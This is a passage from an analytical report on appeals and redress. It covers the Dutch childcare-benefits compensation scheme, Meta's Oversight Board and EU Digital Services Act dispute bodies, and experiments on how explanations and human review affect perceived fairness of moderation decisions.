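Childcare businesses could notice patterns that a single parent could not. Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the childminding agency in the Eindhoven case, represented parents and kept bringing cases and demanding documents. According to Nextens, the agency discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A day-care centre in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin.

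Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published documents and families' stories, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions that ministers had not properly answered. They could collect many cases and make the results public, and members of parliament could summon ministers, but none of them could cancel a debt. This route depended on unusual persistence, so other parents could not have relied on it as a safeguard.

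A parliamentary committee led by Chris van Dam published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It concluded that all three branches of the state had failed people and warned that something similar could happen again.

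The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as Computable reported. In Bovens's terms, this was a consequence for the organisation but not a remedy for the parents, because the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another.

### The state assesses the parents again

The finance ministry, which was responsible for the original decisions, also oversees the special organisation that handles compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026) reports that 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025. The organisation first does a quick test, then a full assessment in which a personal caseworker goes through the records year by year and asks for the parent's own account. A recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average after the full assessment is about €40,400. The operation had cost about €6.9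 billion by the end of 2025, including help with debts and payments to children.

The assessments have wrongly rejected some parents and wrongly recognised others. *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the state secretary's answers to questions from parliament, shows that 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, failed the quick test and then passed the full assessment. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites sources of the newspaper NRC who say that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The ministry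 will not reclaim the money.

Objections could not have revealed the second problem, because a parent who receives €30,000 by mistake has no reason to object. Objections also seldom change whether the ministry recognises someone. By March 2026, only 92 rejected parents had gained recognition through an objection.

| Objections and appeals, end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Objections filed | 19,903 |
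| Objections completed | 11,200 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Appeals to a court about the substance, completed | 1,110 |
| Of these, appeals upheld | 69 |

The organisation agreed fully or partly with the parent in 37% of the objections it ruled on, usually by correcting an amount or assessing a year it had missed. But nearly half of the completed objections ended without a ruling, often in a settlement. The 6% success rate in court is misleading because half of the completed appeals also ended without a judgment, through withdrawal or otherwise. Judges upheld 69 of the 439 appeals they decided on the merits, or 16%.

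A committee of outsiders advises on some objections, but the state secretary appoints its members and the organisation can reject its advice. In the last four months of 2025 the committee gave 400 opinions, while the organisation completed about 1,840 objections. Between September 2025 and March 2026 the organisation rejected the committee's advice to the parent's disadvantage in 24 cases. It does not count the cases where it was more generous than the committee advised.

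### Missed deadlines and redacted files

The law allows 12 weeks to decide an objection when a committee gives advice, with one possible extension of six weeks. In late 2025 the committee's stage alone took an average of 21 weeks from the moment the file was complete, down from 28 weeks the year before.

Parents can ask a judge to set a deadline, and judges have set 17,937 of them. The organisation missed 14,083, or 79%, and had paid about €59 million in penalties for lateness by the end of 2025. So a parent who wins in court may still not get a decision on time. The penalties go to the waiting parents and give the ministry a reason to hurry, but they don't provide more trained staff.

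Parents also waited a long time for their files. In 2025, staff blacked out parts of 13,547 files, and supplying a file took 91 days on average. The average fell to 45 days in 2026, and the state secretary told parliament that supplying files no longer held up the process. The ministry also tested giving lawyers fuller files if they promised confidentiality. The lawyers concluded that this was not worth continuing, because it saved little time and they could not always show the file to their clients. A lawyer who cannot discuss a document with the parent may miss errors in it.

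Parents whose losses exceeded the standard compensation can claim more, and nearly 20,000 had applied by March 2026. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that calculates their losses, or list the losses themselves on the government website MijnHerstel. SGH completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

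The government aims to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In a letter, 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the state secretary partly blames the slow handling of objections for putting this target at risk. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), by mid-October the government was expected to miss the target, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

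Children have had more difficulty getting their cases examined, although the ministry has recognised more than 122,000 of them as affected. Some lived in foster care after the authorities removed them from their families. The government had promised to reassess all the removals in affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for now. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a judgment published on 25 November, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, who had brought the case themselves.

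### What parents think of the process

The ministry's surveys measure parents' satisfaction with its service, not their trust in the state. In the third quarter of 2025, parents gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10 and their personal caseworkers 8.2. They were less satisfied with the objection procedure. In the fourth quarter, 41% gave it a failing mark, and 47% thought the final decision did justice to their situation.

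Most parents surveyed about objections in the previous quarter had found the staff helpful and sympathetic, and many felt they had enough room to tell their story. Procedural justice theory would predict a better result than 41% failing marks. The long delays probably explain part of the difference. Wrong amounts in the decisions may also explain part of it, even where the caseworker was kind.

The parents' choice between the two routes for extra compensation is better evidence of how much they trust the government. The ministry hoped that many would use its own website, where an offer can arrive within a month. An offer from SGH takes about three times as long, and in some regions parents have to join a queue first. Both routes use the same principles to calculate losses, yet four in five parents choose SGH. Some may prefer to tell their story to a person instead of filling in forms. But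 many of these parents once sent the tax authority their receipts and lost their benefit anyway, so they might understandably choose to wait rather than send the government more documents.

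## Appeals against content removal: Meta, its Oversight Board and the EU Digital Services Act

Social media users have more ways to contest a decision than the Dutch parents had, and they use them millions of times a month. Someone in the European Union whose post is removed can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body, or go to court. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which their owner, Meta, created to review its decisions. Losing a post usually matters less than losing a benefit, but a suspended account can cut off someone's income or contact with friends. Leaving a post up can also harm the people it threatens or abuses, so they are among those affected.

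### One post and five rounds of review

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician's speech in parliament on its Facebook page. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He included himself among the guilty. People shared the post about 20,000 times. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes what happened next.

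| Stage | Who decided | Finding | What the outlet saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Automated systems | Possible violation, 45 times | No message on record |
| First human review | A frontline moderator | No violation | No message on record |
| Second human review | Another frontline moderator | Incitement to violence | No message on record, and the post stayed up |
| Escalation | Meta's policy and subject specialists | No violation | No message on record |
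| January to April 2024 | Oversight Board | No violation | A message, an invitation to comment and a published ruling |

The flags sent the post for human review 45 times, but frontline moderators looked at only two of the resulting reports and reached different conclusions. The second moderator's finding could have led to removal, but the post stayed up because the outlet was in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra review before Meta acts against them.

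The specialists were a useful extra layer of review because they considered the whole speech and the political situation, rather than just repeating the moderators' check. They judged that the talk of hanging was rhetoric. Meta told the Board that frontline reviewers find it hard to tell rhetoric from a credible threat.

The first message to the outlet that the Board mentions was sent after the Board had accepted the case. The outlet could then have submitted a statement, but did not. The earlier silence did little harm because the post was still online. If Meta had removed the post, the outlet would have struggled to write a good appeal. Meta allowed threatening language in posts that raise awareness, such as news reports, but until December 2023 that exception appeared only in its internal guidelines, so the outlet might not have known to cite it.

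The Board asked Meta 18 questions. Meta answered all of them but could not supply complete data in time on the Pakistani government's requests to remove content. The Board ruled on 4 April 2024, nearly 11 months after the post appeared and eight weeks after the election that made the speech so newsworthy. If Meta had taken the post down, a ruling to restore it would have come too late for the election.

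In a similar case, Meta removed a post in which a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India reported a Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools for women and girls would reopen. Two human reviewers had wrongly treated the post as praise for a dangerous organisation. Meta could not explain their mistake to the Oversight Board because it did not require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. It therefore could not tell whether the reviewers had misread the post, misunderstood the exception for news or rushed.

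### Who gets the extra review

The Indian newspaper's page had once been in cross-check, but Meta dropped it when it updated the system. Meta guaranteed accounts on the main list a second review by its own employees before a removal, and the Oversight Board thought the post would probably have stayed up if the page had been listed. Two news outlets that published in the same language therefore had very different protection, depending on whether they were on the list.

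A whistleblower revealed Meta's cross-check programme. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of the Board's first five years, Meta created the programme to avoid mistakenly removing content from prominent users and people likely to complain in the media or directly to senior executives. One reasonable argument for this is that a wrongful removal from an account with millions of followers affects more readers. But it means that Meta checks most carefully where a mistake would embarrass it, and that people with no access to journalists or executives get the least protection.

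Extra review before a removal also prolongs the harm to a post's victims. Content from listed users used to stay up for days, and sometimes for weeks or months, while awaiting review. If the post was a threat or an intimate image shared without consent, most of the damage was done before anyone made a decision. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement altogether. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta changed how it compiles and audits the list. Meta also reported cutting the time to resolve most cases by 96% between late 2022 and early 2023.

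The list still has gaps. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, shortly before the US midterm elections. The Board said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why No Kings accounts were not in cross-check. Meta had also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules during an election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and even the Board could not say why the safeguard had failed.

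### What the Oversight Board can change

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. Board members also serve fixed terms. A member deciding a single case therefore has little to fear from Meta, but Meta is not obliged to keep paying, and the Board as a whole depends on its willingness to renew the funding. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) notes that Meta added $30 million in 2024, which funds the Board through 2027.

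Users can appeal to the Board after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses the cases it considers most widely relevant. Its rulings on whether a post stays up are binding, and Meta must also consider whether it can apply them to identical posts in a similar context. The Board can only make recommendations on policy, and Meta has 60 days to respond to them publicly.

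In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The ratio was similar in 2023, with 53 decisions and almost 400,000 appeals, according to Social Media Today. Some decisions cover more than one post, but even a hundred times as many decisions would have reached only about 1% of the people who appealed. For nearly everyone who appealed, Meta's internal decision was final unless they had another route.

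Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board has selected a case. Meta's staff therefore agreed that they had made a mistake in nearly half of the cases when they looked again. This suggests that the questions were not especially hard and that many of the original reviewers lacked time or guidance. It also suggests that Meta could find many more errors by reviewing cases that the Board does not select.

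The Board can help more people by changing a rule than by restoring a post. For example, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and software then automatically removed copies of it. After reviewing the case, the Board urged Meta to watch for images that users often got restored on appeal, and Meta introduced a system to detect them. Another recommendation led Meta to start telling users in 2024 which specific policy their post had allegedly broken.

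The five-year review states that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives 74% of 317, but that figure includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does, so the share that Meta carried out because of the Board is probably lower. The Board asks for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, which is a better check than taking Meta's word. The Board says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

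### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta promised more speech and fewer mistakes. It decided to scan automatically only for illegal content and severe violations, and to wait for a user's report before acting on less severe ones. This should reduce wrongful removals, but people targeted by abuse now have to find and report the posts themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also ended Meta's outside fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. Three months later, the Board said Meta had acted "hastily", according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta later asked for the Board's opinion on extending the notes to other countries. The Board can force Meta to restore a post, but it could only comment on one of the company's largest policy changes after it had happened.

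Since early 2025, Meta has let people who break a less serious rule for the first time avoid a strike, or penalty point, by completing a short lesson about the rule. Nearly 3 million users began the lesson in three months, and more than 80% of them finished it. The option is kinder than an immediate penalty, but it may hide mistakes. A user whose post was harmless can avoid the strike in a few minutes by taking the lesson, while an appeal may fail. The completion rate is therefore a poor measure of how many of the original decisions were right.

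Account bans have received less outside scrutiny than removed posts, although they are more severe. The Board did not take up its first case on how Meta disables accounts until the second half of 2025 (Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It concluded that it had "due process concerns", according to Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Meanwhile, Meta had begun using more advanced AI systems for enforcement, which it had tested with the aim of improving accuracy (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)). If these systems are more accurate, fewer people will need to appeal, but those who do will still need a reviewer who can tell them what they did wrong.

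### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users a legal right to a statement of reasons when a platform removes or demotes their post or suspends their account. The statement must set out the facts, the rule or law the platform relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

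The platform must also run a free internal complaint system, and users have at least six months to complain. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a moderator who confirms the software's answer after three seconds might satisfy the wording. Such a review would be a clear case of Wagner's quasi-automation.

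Users can then go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) explains that these bodies must be impartial, independent, and free or nearly free for users. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in their success. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling. Users can still go to court, where rulings are binding but cases are slow and expensive.

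The complaint system is of little use if people cannot explain what went wrong. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it needlessly hard to report illegal content and contest removals. Meta disagreed, but on 30 November 2026 it accepted binding commitments, avoiding a possible fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, reports that users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and that Meta has four months to make the changes. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

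The text box is an odd concession, because the Oversight Board had already reported that users could add context to appeals under all of Meta's content rules. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech policy alone, and 80% of the users added context. The earlier feature may have been more limited than the new one, or may have worked less well in some places. Either way, the 80% figure shows that most users who appeal want to give their side when they can.

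Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that the problem of unjustified account bans remains unsolved. The figures from the dispute bodies support this criticism.

### What the appeal figures say about error

| Reviewer and type of case | Period | Cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
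| Dispute bodies, cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed posts | April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, posts left up | April 2025 to March 2026 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts | April 2025 to March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the rest from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

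Platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions in two years, thousands of times more than all the dispute bodies have overturned. This is good evidence that internal review can help people. A user whose photo is restored after an internal complaint has a remedy, even if no outsider took part.

The 30% overturn rate covers only challenged decisions, so it is not the platforms' error rate. The 115 million challenged decisions that were not overturned were not necessarily right either, because each platform reviewed its own decisions.

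The dispute bodies' higher rates come from a much smaller group. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a year, while the platforms turned down an average of nearly 60 million internal appeals a year. Few people know that these bodies exist, and those who persist that far probably have unusually strong cases or feelings. Reviewers disagreed with the platforms in 52% of cases about removed posts, which shows that internal review leaves many errors uncorrected, but the total number cannot be inferred from this figure.

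Campaign groups strongly affected the rate for posts left up. Three organisations that fight hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre saw the content, and won 68% of them. Without those cases, the rate would be a little under 60%. Such groups tend to submit clear violations, partly because they want to document a pattern. Their cases are therefore useful for finding weak spots, such as hate speech in Slovak that automated filters missed, but unsuitable for estimating how often platforms make mistakes.

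A falling success rate is just as hard to interpret. The parliamentary question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites figures from HateAid, a group that supports people who face online abuse. Only 7.2% of HateAid's internal complaints to platforms succeeded in 2025, down from 24% in 2024. The platforms may have become less willing to admit mistakes, or they may have made better initial decisions, which would leave weaker complaints. Better initial decisions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 57% of the illegal content that HateAid reported came down after it had used every remedy.

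The Centre also has to judge posts mainly by the platform's own policies, although it takes human rights into account. Those policies cover most cases, because 99% of moderation decisions in early 2025 enforced the platforms' terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. But a user whose post broke a bad rule will usually lose, because the Centre, like Robodebt's internal reviewers, has more scope to review whether a decision followed the rule than whether the rule is fair.

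### Winning a dispute without getting a remedy

The Centre made about 10,300 decisions in the year. In 72% of them, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. Users won 88% of the time if these defaults are counted as wins, but nobody had examined whether the platform was right in the default cases.

The problem is worst in disputes over suspended accounts, the kind that individual users bring most often. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but the Centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it for fewer than 100 of over 4,600 Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to the suspension. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions therefore covers under 3% of the eligible cases, and nobody outside the companies knows whether those cases are typical.

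Even after a full review, a platform may leave its decision unchanged. The Centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its rulings. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases, and knows of only a handful that they implemented. In the other cases, they either rejected the decision or did not respond. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the Centre reviewed 20 cases about racist comments and found against Meta in all of them, but several of the comments remained on Instagram.

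Some users do benefit. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred in line with Meta's rules. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. TikTok told the Centre that it had implemented a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. Decisions take 65 days on average, which is acceptable for an artistic photo but too slow to help much with a post about a protest the following week.

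*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses data from several dispute bodies and also identifies platforms' limited participation and information-sharing as constraints. Two of its authors work for such a body. It suggests stronger incentives and better technical systems. In the Commission's case against Meta, the incentive was the threat of a fine, which led to a better appeal form for every EU user of Facebook and Instagram, while more than 1,000 individual rulings led to very few removals. However, the Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024, and the new form may not arrive until the end of March 2027.

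Making the rulings binding would be more direct. The main argument against it is that private bodies would then decide what platforms must publish, even though users choose which body hears their case and two bodies might read the same rule differently. A more modest change would require platforms to send the disputed content to the body, implement each ruling or explain why not, and publish totals for both outcomes. Users would at least learn what happened to their case, and a regulator could see which companies routinely ignored the rulings.

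### How removed users describe their appeals

*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users. They described the appeals as opaque and unfair. The paper sums up their experience as facing an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge", since they believed the same automated system had accused them, convicted them and rejected their appeal.

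Transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers to recovering their accounts. According to Are, platforms have designed processes that exclude the needs of marginalised users. This is plausible because rules on nudity and sexual content affect these users more than most, and a reviewer with little time may confuse sex education with pornography. The Capitol Forum's *EU Rules Aimed to Help Users Fight Platform Censorship* reports that the charity The Eve Appeal had a similar problem when Instagram removed an educational illustration of vulvar anatomy.

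The interviews are good evidence of how the process looks to people who went through it and lost. They cannot show how common such experiences are, or how many of the removals were mistakes. They also cannot establish that no human took part, since a user who receives a standard message cannot tell who or what decided. But that uncertainty is a failure of the process, because people cannot judge a reviewer's neutrality without knowing whether there was a reviewer.

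Instagram's Account Status tool, which was supposed to make the platform more transparent, shows users when Instagram will not recommend their content to others and lets them appeal. In a follow-up study, *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*, Are (2026) surveyed 100 people who post about pole dancing, a group whose posts Instagram had hidden by mistake in 2019. According to LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory*, 72% said that being able to appeal had not improved their experience, and 65% said the same of the notifications. Respondents complained that the tool notified them of a restriction without explaining the reason or how to fix it.

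The hundred creators, all from one niche, are not typical Instagram users, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Still, their complaint is specific and easy to check. A notice that names a guideline but not the offending detail formally meets a demand for transparency, yet leaves the user unable to write a useful appeal. Experiments can show more reliably than surveys whether better explanations would make such users trust the platform more.

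### The argument about scale and cost

Platforms defend their approach mainly by pointing to the volume of posts. Users post billions of items a day on Meta's services, and no company could give each one a hearing. Even the Oversight Board considers automated moderation essential at this scale. Meta also defends simple rules for reviewers. In the Taliban case, it explained that it prefers moderators not to guess what a user meant, because avoiding such guesses reduces bias and inconsistency and keeps the system scalable. If the intention is unclear, moderators remove the post. Two moderators are more likely to agree on what a post says than on what its author was thinking, but the policy puts satirists and journalists at a disadvantage because their posts often depend on context.

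Some critics do not accept that the scale excuses the result. One of them, Penfrat, told Dawn that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster", with the power to make systemic changes. The Board's supporters reply that one policy change can resolve thousands of cases without the Board hearing each one. Both sides are partly right, because a policy change helps the many people affected by a bad rule but not someone whose post a moderator misread.

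The cost argument is also weaker for appeals than for initial decisions, because far fewer people appeal than post. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 165 million internal appeals in the EU, the work would take 5.5 million hours over two years. At 1,600 working hours a year, that would require about 1,700 full-time reviewers across all platforms, or about 8,600 if each appeal took ten minutes. Hiring that many reviewers, in many languages, would be a substantial undertaking, but not an impossible one for an industry that includes some of the world's richest companies. A better appeals process would probably lead more people to appeal, which would raise the cost.

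Platforms could save some reviewing effort by ranking cases. Meta already has a system for finding removals that are likely to be mistakes, and in the Taliban case the Oversight Board recommended assigning more reviewers to that system in every language. Moderators could also record a short reason for each removal, which would take a few seconds and help the next reviewer know what to check.

YouTube raised a separate objection about privacy in 2025, saying that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the safeguards needed to receive users' data, and pointed to its own appeals system, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The concern was legitimate, because a suspended account may contain private messages or other people's personal details. But the two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began to send content. A platform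 that says it cannot find the post for which it banned someone is harder to defend, because if its staff cannot find the post for an outside reviewer, they could hardly have examined it when the user appealed.

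## Experiments on whether appeals and explanations change trust

Most people who complain about an appeal have lost it, so interviews with them cannot separate the effect of a bad procedure from that of an unwelcome result. Experiments can, by randomly giving some participants an appeal, an explanation or a human reviewer and comparing their ratings with those of the other participants. Procedural justice theory predicts that participants given one of these will find the decision fairer, even if it goes against them. The experiments only partly support this. Ratings often depend more on what people think of the decision than on how it was made, and offering an appeal sometimes makes no difference.

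### Appeals that did not help

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal against social media moderation with no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt they had. To the researchers' surprise, none of the appeal designs improved these ratings.

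The appeals that participants wrote suggest one reason. Many disputed the decision, but participants also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address these objections, so an appeal does little for someone who thinks software should not judge their posts at all.

The experiment's set-up is another possible reason. *AppealMod* (2023), a study of real appeals on Reddit, points out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the appeals could not change the outcome. Participants therefore did the work of appealing with no chance of winning. If they already believed that Facebook does what it wants, as the title of the experiment's paper puts it, the exercise would have confirmed their view. The result also does not rule out a small benefit from appeals.

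Even a successful appeal can leave the system that caused the complaint unchanged. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but individual appeals did not change the automated system, just as individual wins at the tribunal did not change Robodebt's method. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

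The same researchers ran nine workshops with 33 people, all artists, LGBTQ+ users or people of colour, and asked them to design something better. The participants wanted people like themselves involved in the process, clearer communication and more compassion. The workshops did not test whether these proposals would raise trust.

An appeal can improve perceived fairness when it gives people real control. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites an experiment in which a group divided goods among its members with an algorithm's help. Participants considered the result fairer when they could correct or appeal it. They were cooperating and could change the outcome, which made their situation much friendlier than a dispute with a platform.

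### Experts, juries and agreement with the decision

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked whether it matters who makes moderation decisions. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The posts were real examples of possible incitement, hate speech or misinformation, chosen because people disagreed about them. The researchers picked at random whether to say each one had stayed up or come down, and told participants this only at the end.

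After each decision, participants answered five questions about their satisfaction with how the process had handled the case, whether they trusted it, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The answers produced a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

Experts scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. They also scored about one point higher than contractors, but that difference could be due to chance. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief on the study, overstates the result by including contractors among the processes that participants found less legitimate than experts.

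Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. Scores were about 7.4 points higher among participants who most agreed with the outcome than among those who most disagreed, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores.

The comparison probably understates how much procedure matters. It compares the effect of going from one extreme of opinion to the other with the effect of changing a label, on posts chosen to be divisive. The experiment also tested the reputations of the four processes more than their quality, because the researchers deliberately kept the descriptions short to capture people's existing attitudes. A participant who read "expert panel" learned almost nothing about who the experts were or how they worked, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

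A second result is harder to reconcile with procedural justice theory. If a trusted procedure helps people accept decisions they dislike, disagreement should lower an expert panel's score less than an algorithm's. Pan and colleagues found no clear sign of this, as disagreement lowered the score by about the same amount for all four processes. But they had fewer than 400 ratings, which is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

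Participants' comments show that they did not equate impartiality with legitimacy. Half named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, yet a third named it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it could not understand people. Independence from Facebook seemed to matter less than the researchers had expected. A quarter of participants thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, but only 8% of those who considered the expert panel most impartial gave its independence as a reason. Outside review may protect people better than internal review, but the experts' being outsiders was not the main reason these users favoured them.

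### Giving a reason for a removal

In the largest of these experiments, 2,870 participants in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal each saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021, *Common sense or censorship*). The notice identified the moderator as either a person or an algorithm. It said only that the post broke the rules, added a link to the community guidelines, or gave the specific reason.

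Participants rated the human and the algorithm about equally on fairness, legitimacy and trust. The only clear difference was in transparency, which they rated on a seven-point scale.

| Content of the notice | Algorithm | Human moderator |
|---|---|---|
| No specific reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

When the notice included no specific reason for the decision, participants considered the algorithm more transparent than the human, although they received the same amount of information from both. They may have assumed that software applies a fixed rule, while a person could have any motive. The difference disappeared when the notice contained more information.

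Giving a specific reason for removing a post made the process seem more transparent but no fairer, perhaps because participants had just read the offending post and could guess why it was removed. An explanation should matter more when the reason is obscure, as it was for people who received a Robodebt letter.

Compared with giving no reason, the link to the guidelines lowered ratings of trust and of the outcome's fairness by about a quarter of a point. The drop in fairness occurred mostly when the moderator was an algorithm. Readers given a link have to work out which of many rules applies, and Instagram users had a similar complaint about its Account Status notices.

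This does not mean that platforms should hide their guidelines. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) studied Reddit users whose posts moderators had actually removed, and concluded that community guidelines and helpful feedback improve attitudes about fairness. Rules that people can read before they post may well help more than a link sent with the penalty.

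In the three-country experiment, the kind of post had a larger effect than the notice. Participants rated removing hate speech as a fairer outcome than removing profanity, by 0.8 points in Portugal and 1.2 in the United States. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) found something similar for penalties in an experiment with 200 American social media users. For racist or sexist posts that broke no law, participants rated a warning about 4.2 out of 5 for fairness and a permanent ban about 3.7. For illegal posts about terrorism, they rated the ban slightly fairer than the warning. Participants were judging whether the penalty fitted the offence, and a better notice cannot change whether it does.

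In the three-country experiment, the moderator was always right that the post contained profanity or hate speech, so the results cannot show how people react to mistakes. People tend to blame algorithms more than humans for mistakes. The data are also from April 2020, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and attitudes to automated decisions may have changed since.

### Human reviewers and the right to contest

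A person who loses a benefit or is refused a loan may want a reason, a human reviewer and a way to challenge the result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested all three together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who had applied to a bank for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. An algorithm assessed the application, and the bank refused it.

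The versions of the story differed in three ways. In some, the bank explained how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. In some, an employee checked the cases in which the algorithm was unsure. Finally, some versions gave Kim no way to contest the refusal, some let Kim object and send new information to the same system, and others let Kim ask a new human reviewer to decide afresh on the existing information.

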